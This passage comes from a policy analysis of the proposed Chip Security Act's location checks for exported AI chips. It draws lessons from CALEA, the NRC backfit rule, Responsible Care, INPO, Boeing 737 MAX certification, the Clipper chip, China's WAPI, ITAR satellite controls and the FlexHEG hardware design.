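The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept the whole industry standard, including both features the privacy groups opposed, and added six of the FBI's nine items. A federal appeals court struck down four of the six in August 2000 because the FCC had not properly explained why the law required them or addressed their effects on cost and privacy. The FCC reinstated all four in April 2002 with a fuller explanation and told companies to provide them by the end of June. Industry and government had taken seven and a half years to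 settle the requirements for ordinary telephone networks.

The episode partly supports the friction argument. The industry's design survived intact, so companies that had built it did not have to start again. But they had to add features that their own committee had rejected, and a safe harbor that anyone could challenge did not protect them from this extra work. FBI officials had taken part in discussions of the standard from early on, but their participation was not enough to produce agreement. Boiler makers and the states wanted the same thing from their code, while telephone companies and the FBI disagreed about how much surveillance the law required. Chipmakers and Commerce could easily disagree in a similar way about how well a chip must resist tampering by its owner.

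The Chip Security Act would give industry less protection than CALEA did. Commerce would decide which mechanisms are acceptable, so a chipmaker that followed a shared standard would have no safe harbor until Commerce approved that standard.

In 2005 the FCC also extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network, and gave them until May 2007 to comply. The FCC (2006) let these companies meet the requirement by following an industry standard or by hiring a trusted third party to handle wiretaps.

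#### Who paid

Congress authorised $500 million to help companies modify equipment they had installed by 1 January 1995. Companies generally had to pay to make later equipment compliant. They could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not "reasonably achievable", and FCC (1999) guidance set out the factors it would consider. If the FCC agreed, the government had to cover the extra cost or treat the company as compliant.

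The FBI used much of the money to buy software licences from the few companies that made telephone switches, so that carriers could upgrade without paying for the software. The same approach would suit AI chips, because one payment to Nvidia could fund firmware for a large share of the chips in use. But chipmakers could reasonably pay for location-check firmware themselves, so public money would matter more for replacing hardware.

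The industry finished its standard almost three years after the cut-off date. Equipment that carriers bought in between was too new for reimbursement, but it was made too early to have the required features built in. This kind of scheme would be fairer if the cut-off were the date on which companies know what they have to build.

#### The security of built-in access

Spies can also use interception functions built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's, by activating such functions in the network's Ericsson switches. A software update had installed the functions even though Vodafone had not bought the option to use and monitor them. CALEA did not apply to the Greek switches, but they had the same kind of capability that it requires. The case counts against relying on a chipmaker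 to ship a control switched off, since an intruder may be able to switch it on.

In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies. The hackers copied many call records and some information related to court-ordered surveillance requests. They entered through ordinary weaknesses in the networks, so CALEA did not necessarily let them in, though it had required the companies to have sensitive surveillance systems that hackers could target.

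CALEA has some safeguards. A carrier's own employee must activate each wiretap, and the FCC requires carriers to file security plans. In January 2025 the FCC also ruled that the law required companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew that ruling in November, after a change of administration.

A timed location check exposes far less than a wiretap. Thieves would be more tempted by the record that the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep of each exported chip's location and user, which would show where America's allies keep their most powerful computers. Commerce could reduce the damage from a theft by leaving detailed locations with the companies and having them report only failed checks, but it would then depend more on the companies' honesty.

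### Deciding when old equipment must change

Regulators often limit the burden of new rules on equipment already in use. CALEA did this with funding, and other rules do it with exemptions or long transition periods. The Circular tells agencies to allow a reasonable interval before an updated standard takes effect, so companies can adapt their products. These measures reduce the cost of a change but don't help an agency decide whether the change is worth making.

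The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies its backfit rule when a new requirement, or a new interpretation of an old one, would force a licensed plant to change its equipment, design or procedures. The NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety or security, and that this increase justifies the cost. To compare the two, it puts a dollar value on each person-rem of radiation avoided. Person-rem measures the combined dose of everyone exposed. In 2022 the NRC raised that value from $2,000 to $5,200, so a change expected to avoid 1,000 person-rem would be worth $5.2 million, plus other benefits such as avoided property damage.

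The rule has exceptions that let the NRC ignore cost when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to make a plant comply with an existing requirement. A court struck down the 1985 version because it seemed to let the agency consider cost when deciding what counted as adequate protection. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the court upheld it in 1989.

#### Three Mile Island

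The rule was partly a response to the many requirements that followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The NRC told plants to add instruments, review their control rooms, build emergency centres and improve training. Operators had to fit much of the equipment to reactors already running.

Nobody has cleanly isolated the cost of these retrofits, because nuclear costs were already rising before the accident. The US Energy Information Administration found that the cost of running and modifying plants, excluding fuel, rose by more than 10% a year after inflation between 1974 and 1984, and it linked part of the increase to regulation. Late changes probably raised costs more at plants still under construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues (*Joule*, 2020) found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision caused more than half of the increase in construction costs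 between 1976 and 1987. Redesign raises these expenses, but so does poor management, so the finding does not show how much of the increase regulation caused.

Some of the work also turned out to be unnecessary. After the accident, the NRC required systems to sample radioactive coolant and air during an emergency. About 20 years later, it concluded that operators did not need them to manage an accident and let plants remove them. A careful cost test might have shown this earlier, though regulators in 1980 knew much less about how such accidents develop.

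A backfit rule for AI chips would be most useful for hardware. Taking a data centre out of service to fit new parts could cost more than the parts. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose $4.8 million a day. The benefit would be harder to measure, because Commerce has no accepted value for preventing a chip from being smuggled, whereas the NRC has one for a dose of radiation. A government that considered diversion an urgent security threat would probably also want an exception like the NRC's for adequate protection, which would remove the cost test in the cases that chipmakers worry about most.

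An agency can also adopt an industry standard without accepting everything the industry later adds to it. According to NIST, the NRC incorporates ASME's codes into its regulations but publishes a list of the "Code Cases" (ASME's approved alternatives to its normal rules) that plants may not use. Commerce could similarly adopt a chip standard but exclude an option it thought too easy to cheat.

### Who can read the standard

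People should be able to read the rules that bind them, but many standards bodies pay for their work by selling the text of their standards. ASME's general counsel told a House subcommittee that ASME funds new standards by selling and licensing existing ones, and that it cannot stop a government from citing its work in a law (Delli Venneri, 2026, *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri*).

US courts have not agreed on whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Recent cases have depended on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In a case brought by the standards body ASTM, a federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the company UpCodes was likely to succeed in defending its free online copies of standards incorporated into building codes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y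 for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) notes that the ruling was preliminary and that the court lacked good evidence on how much revenue ASTM would lose.

Congress is considering a compromise, the U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let a standards body keep its copyright on text incorporated into law if it made that text free to read online, according to IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026). Pauley told Congress that the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire and electrical codes, supports the bill. ASME opposes it because free access would reduce its sales.

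Chip security standards can mostly avoid this problem. Caliptra and DMTF's version of SPDM are already free to read, and large chip and computing companies can pay for the work, so it doesn't have to be funded by selling copies. Commerce could cite those free versions and require that later standards also be free to read. It would still have good reason to keep detailed results of laboratory attacks on particular chips confidential, since a smuggler could use them to defeat the control.

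## Whether self-regulation has made dangerous industries safer

A standard protects people only if somebody checks that companies follow it. American chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have done much of that checking themselves, with very different results. The chemical industry offers the best statistical evidence, because its plants must report toxic emissions to the government every year and some companies stayed out of the industry's self-regulation programme.

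### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and judged its own progress. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

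King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared programme members with the rest of the industry between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms; 130 of those firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and scored each plant on the gap between its actual emissions and their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

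Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. That test relied entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it.

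Companies choose whether to join a self-regulation programme, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. A firm might join because it is struggling to cut its pollution, and the programme would then look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method works only if cleaner techniques developed in New Jersey don't spread to Louisiana, which they tested indirectly.

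The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That would cancel about four years of the industry's average improvement. An earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, had found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and increases of 7–9% in a few. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

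The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their main estimate was that membership in the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A simpler comparison of matched plants estimated that it prevented 0.66, less than a quarter as many.

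One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Chip smuggling is more like emissions, because most of the harm falls on people outside the chip company.

#### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify its members. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who spoke for the association, responded to criticism from Lenox by citing new outside checks. The certification scheme started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

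Third-party certification made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

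Much of this is probably due to what the auditors checked. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not to reach any particular level of emissions. A comparable auditor for chips would confirm that Nvidia had an export compliance department without counting the GPUs in a Malaysian data centre. By 2002, the law also required non-members to do most of the same things as members. The draft reports that regulations then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

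### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A team of INPO staff and experts on loan from other utilities visits each plant about every two years. The team watches people at work, compares their practices with the industry's best, and grades the plant.

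The inspectors' reports are confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak freely but prevents the public from checking the institute's judgement. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade is embarrassing. If a company does not fix a problem, the institute can take it to the company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged the institute in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. Pressure from the institute can lead to a plant's shutdown, according to the same slides.

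#### Money and shared liability

A bad grade also costs money. Ellis, a retired admiral who ran the institute, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. Operators can't easily switch to a more lenient insurer, because one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear plants, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible for a plant outside the institute to get insured.

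Reactor owners are also liable for one another's accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner buys private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, the owners of all 95 reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. Each owner therefore has a direct financial reason to care how the others train their reactor operators.

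Besides its financial cost, another serious accident could turn the public and Congress against nuclear power altogether. According to an NRC document, the utilities set up the institute knowing that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

#### The regulator behind the institute

The NRC can close a plant whose operator ignores its peers. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown its assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

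Both bodies also intervened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC shut it down in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. The NRC could shut the plant, but its rules gave it less influence over who ran the company.

Government inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still spend thousands of hours on each reactor, even those in the NRC's best performance category. That category included 90 of the 95 reactors in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

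#### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors improved greatly after 1979. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and since the early 2000s they have produced around 90%. That measures reliability more than safety, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's counts of significant events and emergency shutdowns also fell sharply.

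Nobody can say how much of this the institute caused. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and some of the worst plants closed. *Nuclear Power in Deregulated Markets* (Numark and MacDougall) also discusses mergers between operators and a shift towards regulation based on measured risk. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency at the plants involved.

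Because the institute recruited every operator, researchers also had no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is common in concentrated industries, where almost every firm adopts a programme at the same time. Evaluators of a scheme that covered Nvidia, AMD and the few other makers of AI chips would have the same problem.

Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the institute nor the NRC had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

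The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry copy the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had said beforehand that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary of the findings for British railways, also treats that as the key point. The commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute could not credibly police an industry for which it lobbied. Oil companies nevertheless set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside it in 2011. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which attacked the Chip Security Act's mandates, would be an equally poor choice to inspect its own members.

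### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. The company pays them, but in this role they are supposed to act for the government. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of these employees. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

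Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful at low speeds, and the FAA's certification engineers did not properly understand the change.

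The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first let Boeing handle 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, and eventually 79 of 91. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had described parts of the system in separate documents, so nobody at the agency evaluated it as a whole.

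The House transportation committee's 2020 report was the harshest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

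A committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA would not necessarily have done better alone. The wider safety record supports this view to some extent. US passenger airlines, flying mostly aircraft certified with delegated checks, went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. The inquiries provide a stronger case against delegating work that the regulator no longer understands than against delegation in general.

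Congress kept the system but tightened it. Under a law of December 2020, the FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and company managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review the most important new features itself before it can delegate work on them. The reforms have not removed the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's new arrangements still left room for retaliation against the employees who act for the FAA.

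The Chip Security Act would let American cloud companies vouch for their own chips. The employee who signed a company's statement would have a similar conflict of interest, and the Commerce Department would have few staff to check the statement. Commerce could reduce the risk by counting the chips itself at a few randomly chosen sites.

The crashes also cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so a company can have a large financial interest in safety and still neglect it when a deadline is close and the danger seems remote.

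### RAND's comparison of security regimes

The chemical, nuclear and aviation programmes mostly aimed to prevent accidents and pollution. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at security instead in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They chose a diverse set of seven American regimes that require companies in high-risk sectors, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to meet common security standards. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

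They found that a successful regime needs four elements:

- a lead body with enough authority, money and expertise;
- clear security requirements;
- ways to verify compliance, such as audits and incident reports;
- enforcement, through penalties or the loss of a benefit such as government business.

When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained. Nvidia's rule for overseas neoclouds is incomplete by this test because it has no published penalties.

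Mitch and colleagues then rated four possible models for companies that develop advanced AI.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Sparing industry a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Government approval of developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
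| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are expert judgements about AI developers, not chipmakers. All seven cases were regimes that enforce a standard, so none directly tested self-regulation. The low rating is based on the reasoning that market pressure alone would lead to uneven security. That reasoning is plausible, and the Responsible Care studies support it.

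The rating may even be too favorable for chip exports, because a developer loses something valuable when its model is stolen, while a chipmaker has already sold a chip by the time it is smuggled.

The industry-run model scores only slightly better on security than pure self-regulation, although the nuclear institute is also industry-run. Mitch and colleagues assumed that companies would join mainly to avoid damage to their reputations. Nuclear operators have much stronger reasons to join because of their insurance and the NRC.

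### Whether AI chipmakers meet the conditions

According to Andrew King, one of the two economists who first tested Responsible Care, successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often use outsiders to check compliance, and have a forum for revising the rules (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The nuclear case adds a condition that is harder to copy: each company suffers for the others' failures.

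#### Shared fate

AI chipmakers' fortunes are only partly tied together. Large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips could lead Congress to restrict every chipmaker's exports, and the April 2025 rules applied to AMD as well as Nvidia. But no chipmaker is penalized when a rival's product reaches China, and a customer that Nvidia turns away may buy from AMD.

The AI chip market is also more concentrated than the nuclear power industry. Nuclear operators were numerous, and most served their own regions without competing for customers, so they could share safety information and criticise one another freely. Nvidia sells so many of the chips that AMD could have perfect controls and still suffer from new restrictions. AMD would have little power to make Nvidia improve, and it would have a commercial interest in finding fault.

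Congress could create some shared liability by requiring exporters to pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales. The fund would be drawn on whenever investigators traced smuggled chips. Nvidia would pay most of the money, so the fund would work more like a deposit that Nvidia could lose through its own conduct than like the nuclear industry's mutual insurance.

#### Outside audit

Nvidia's rule is stronger on this point because BIS is supposed to carry out the audits. Responsible Care's record suggests that the audits must check for missing chips as well as good procedures.

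Auditing the chips in a data centre is harder than inspecting a reactor, because chips can be moved. The auditor has to find out which chips are missing, and needs the chipmaker's sales records to know which ones should be there. Attestation and location checks would help, because an auditor could test many chips remotely and make site visits only for those that failed to respond.

#### A credible regulator

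BIS can refuse export licences, which every chipmaker fears. Nvidia's conduct in 2026 suggests that the threat of new law also works. But a threat is useful only if the regulator can tell who deserves to be punished, and BIS has no inspection programme comparable to the NRC's, which spends thousands of hours on each reactor. A chipmaker could also relax its checks once Congress turned to other issues, whereas the NRC keeps inspecting reactors even in years without an accident.

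#### Public evidence

Every large chemical plant had to publish its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, so outsiders were able to discover that the program was not cutting pollution. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. This is currently true of chip exports. Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling has far too wide a range to show whether a new control has worked.

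Commerce could narrow this gap by publishing how many chips each chipmaker has exported, how many passed a check in the past year and how many nobody can account for. Those totals need not reveal any customer's location. They would let outsiders compare Nvidia's controls with AMD's and see whether either was improving.

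## The risks of fixing a standard too early

An early standard would spare chipmakers some redesign, but it would also commit them to mechanisms that nobody has tested on millions of chips. If those mechanisms proved bad, chipmakers would have to redesign their chips anyway, and the law might have to change first.

### The case for waiting

The stronger mechanisms, such as off-switches and limits on linking chips, are still immature, and even engineers who want such controls are unsure how well they will work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, were confident that some version of their design was feasible, but did not know whether it could be secure enough without making chips much worse value for money. People with physical access to commercial chips have repeatedly defeated the protections built into them. If a government made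 today's best protection compulsory, it might find in three years that the protection doesn't work.

The people who write a standard also have to guess what governments will want to control years later. The United States dropped link speed as a test for exported chips after only a year. A chip that meters training would be less useful if developers came to rely more on running finished models for longer.

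If chipmakers share a design, they also share its flaws. The original Wi-Fi standard of 1997 included an encryption scheme called WEP, which manufacturers everywhere used. When researchers broke it in 2001, Wi-Fi equipment around the world became insecure at once. WEP came from a voluntary industry standard, so chipmakers would run the same risk if they agreed on a design among themselves. But Nvidia sells most AI chips, so a flaw in its proprietary design would affect most of the market even without a standard. A published design would at least give outsiders a chance to find the flaw before attackers do.

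### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone line. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US federal standard, but officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, an AT&T cryptographer at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to rebuild its product around the chip and recalled the DES version.

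AT&T therefore had to change a finished product to suit a later government standard, as the friction argument predicts. But agreeing on a common standard early would not have prevented this. DES was already a common standard, and the government objected to it because the police could not break it.

Each Clipper chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy in two parts, one at NIST and one at the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip also sent a field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police with a court order could collect both parts of the secret key, use them to decrypt the key for the call, and listen. The chip at the other end was supposed to decrypt the call only if it had received a valid field.

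The White House announced the Clipper plan in April 1993, and NIST asked for comments. Only two of the 320 it received were favourable (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015), but NIST still adopted the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* in February 1994. The standard made the use of Clipper voluntary but kept its cipher secret. It was also explicitly "not an interoperability standard", so manufacturers needed further specifications to make their devices work together.

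Within months, Blaze found a serious flaw while testing a related chip that the NSA had given him. A user could keep the strong encryption while making the extra field useless to the police. Outside experts had already examined the cipher for the government and found no serious weakness. They had not found this flaw because it was in the part that enforced police access.

Few people wanted the phones. A 1993 government memo in the archive of the privacy group EPIC describes a plan for AT&T to make 9,000 of the devices for federal buyers, for about $9 million in total. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units across four models by early 1996, and that the Clipper-only model sold mainly to US government customers. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten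 years, according to Blaze's notes to the Flickr photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

By January 1995 an industry analyst was calling Clipper dead, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until October 2015. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015) gave as the reason that the government no longer approved the cipher.

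Kehl and colleagues describe Blaze's discovery as the final blow to Clipper. But Blaze thinks the market would have rejected even a sound version, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required special hardware. He adds that a database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly paper on the policy's failure, lists other possible causes, including legal challenges and companies' fears for their foreign sales. It notes that researchers have done little to establish how much each cause mattered.

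Clipper shows several dangers of a design standard written by government. Officials chose one secret cipher and required it to run in hardware just as software was becoming a cheaper option. A single company programmed all the chips, and the National Research Council notes that every chip contained the same "family key", which protected the extra field. If the design had been public, independent researchers might have found the flaw before AT&T built any phones.

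The standard's purpose was also a problem. Later in the 1990s the government stopped insisting on a particular chip and proposed that companies build their own systems, with approved private agents holding the keys. Those proposals failed too, because many companies and users objected to government access in any form. A more flexible standard for AI chips could also fail if foreign customers object to its purpose, though a location check gives them less reason to object than a wiretap would.

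### Foreign trust and rival standards

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to include tracking, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. The Chip Security Act was still a bill that no committee had approved, so a proposal was enough to raise suspicion.

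Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The security concern may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Similar concerns in Malaysia or the Gulf states would be a more serious problem for Washington, which wants those countries to keep buying American chips.

#### China's own wireless standard

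China had tried to impose its own security standard two decades earlier. In May 2003 it issued rules requiring all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country to use a Chinese scheme, WAPI, from December. China had good reason to want something better than WEP, which had known weaknesses. But WAPI was incompatible with the international standard, and China had not made the encryption details generally available to foreign chipmakers, according to eWeek's *Chinas Wi-Fi Security Stance Ruffling Feathers* (2003).

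After meetings with industry, China postponed the WAPI requirement until June 2004, according to a US trade association's timeline in *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004). Intel and Broadcom said they would not make WAPI equipment. eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004) reported that China postponed the requirement indefinitely in April 2004, after talks with American trade officials.

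China then sought international approval for WAPI. The rival proposal was 802.11i, a replacement for WEP developed by the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard. In February 2005 the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt, accusing the IEEE of breaking the rules to promote its proposal, according to Government Technology. Members of the International Organization for Standardization chose 802.11i in March 2006. China still planned to promote WAPI at home, partly to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, according to FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected*. It later allowed Wi-Fi phones onto its market if they also supported WAPI.

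Even a very large market could not make the world adopt its standard, though it could make manufacturers add a second one. If the United States, the EU and China each required a different location check, a GPU might have to carry all three, and each would add code that an attacker could exploit.

### The satellite export law

Critics of the Chip Security Act often cite a 1998 law on satellites. Members of Congress feared that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches, so Congress reclassified commercial satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department took over licensing in March 1999. By December 2000, some of the law's strongest supporters had conceded that Congress might have gone too far, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000).

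The French company Alcatel began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, which supposedly contained no American parts that would need a licence. Customers could then launch it on a Chinese rocket without US approval.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) makes the official case that the law hurt American companies. It repeats an earlier finding that the US share of world revenue from making satellites fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Companies also blamed ITAR licensing for an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

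Other estimates vary widely. The Space Review, drawing partly on conversations with satellite executives, put manufacturers' losses from 1999 to the mid-2000s at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. The industry's trade association claimed losses of $20.8 billion for 1999 to 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the official average. A Breaking Defense article attributes to CSIS a much steeper fall in market share, from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008.

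Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the law's critics blame it for too much. The US share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. The early decline also coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted several American satellite companies. Alcatel's successor had stopped selling ITAR-free satellites by 2013. An investigation found that its most successful supposedly ITAR-free model contained American parts that had needed licences.

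His best argument is that ITAR-free satellites came too late to explain more than very little of the fall between 2002 and 2005. The first one flew in April 2005, and the statistics record revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the customer orders it. The Space Review reports that Alcatel doubled its market share to more than 20% between 1998 and 2004, but that figure may be based on orders instead of launches.

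The American share might have risen even further without the law, as Hoffner concedes, so the later recovery doesn't prove that the law was harmless. The companies' reports of lost sales are more direct evidence than market share, although companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame ITAR. American manufacturers probably lost some sales because of the law, but there is no good evidence that it caused most of the 22-point fall.

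Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, warned in Townhall in November 2026 that Congress was about to repeat the mistake with chips. He noted that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States already bars Nvidia from selling its best chips there, so those figures don't show how a buyer in Malaysia would react to a location check. Buyers of the most powerful AI chips also have fewer alternatives for now than satellite buyers, who could turn to established European manufacturers.

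Tiahrt's better point is that the law was hard to change. The classification was written into statute, so officials could not correct it on their own. Reform took nearly 15 years, even though the Defense and State Departments had concluded by then that the controls were harming American industry and security.

### Making a standard easier to change

Performance standards are the simplest way to avoid locking in a bad design, since companies could replace a flawed check without waiting for a new rule. They would not help if most companies had bought the same flawed component. They also would not have helped satellite makers, whose problem was the licensing system, not the design of their satellites.

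Congress could also give a rule an expiry date, so that officials would have to decide whether it still works before renewing it. But a chip can take several years to develop, and a company might not invest in new circuits for a requirement that could lapse before the chip goes on sale. It would be better for approval of a particular method to expire, say after five years, while the duty to detect diversion continues. The Chip Security Act's repeated studies of stronger mechanisms partly serve this purpose, but Congress could also require reviews of the mechanisms already in use.

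Companies can also build hardware that can be updated to follow new rules. After researchers broke WEP, the Wi-Fi industry released an interim replacement, WPA, that much existing equipment could run after a firmware update, but the stronger encryption in 802.11i often required new hardware. Similarly, an AI chip with spare processing power and well-protected keys could accept many changes, but not all.

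### FlexHEG and updatable rules

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would let companies build the hardware first and leave many of the rules until later. It would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a separate secure processor. In Petrie and colleagues' design, everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. Updating the processor's firmware would change the rules without changing the AI chip.

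Depending on the firmware, the same hardware could limit the size of a training run, require a current licence or make developers run a standard safety test during training. It could also prove that developers had followed a rule without revealing their data. The design would be public so that outsiders could check it for back doors. The processor would not send out information without the owner's permission.

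An update would need signatures from a fixed number of authorised parties, such as four out of five. No single government could then impose a rule, though any two of the five could block one. To keep the rules current, the secure processor could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months.

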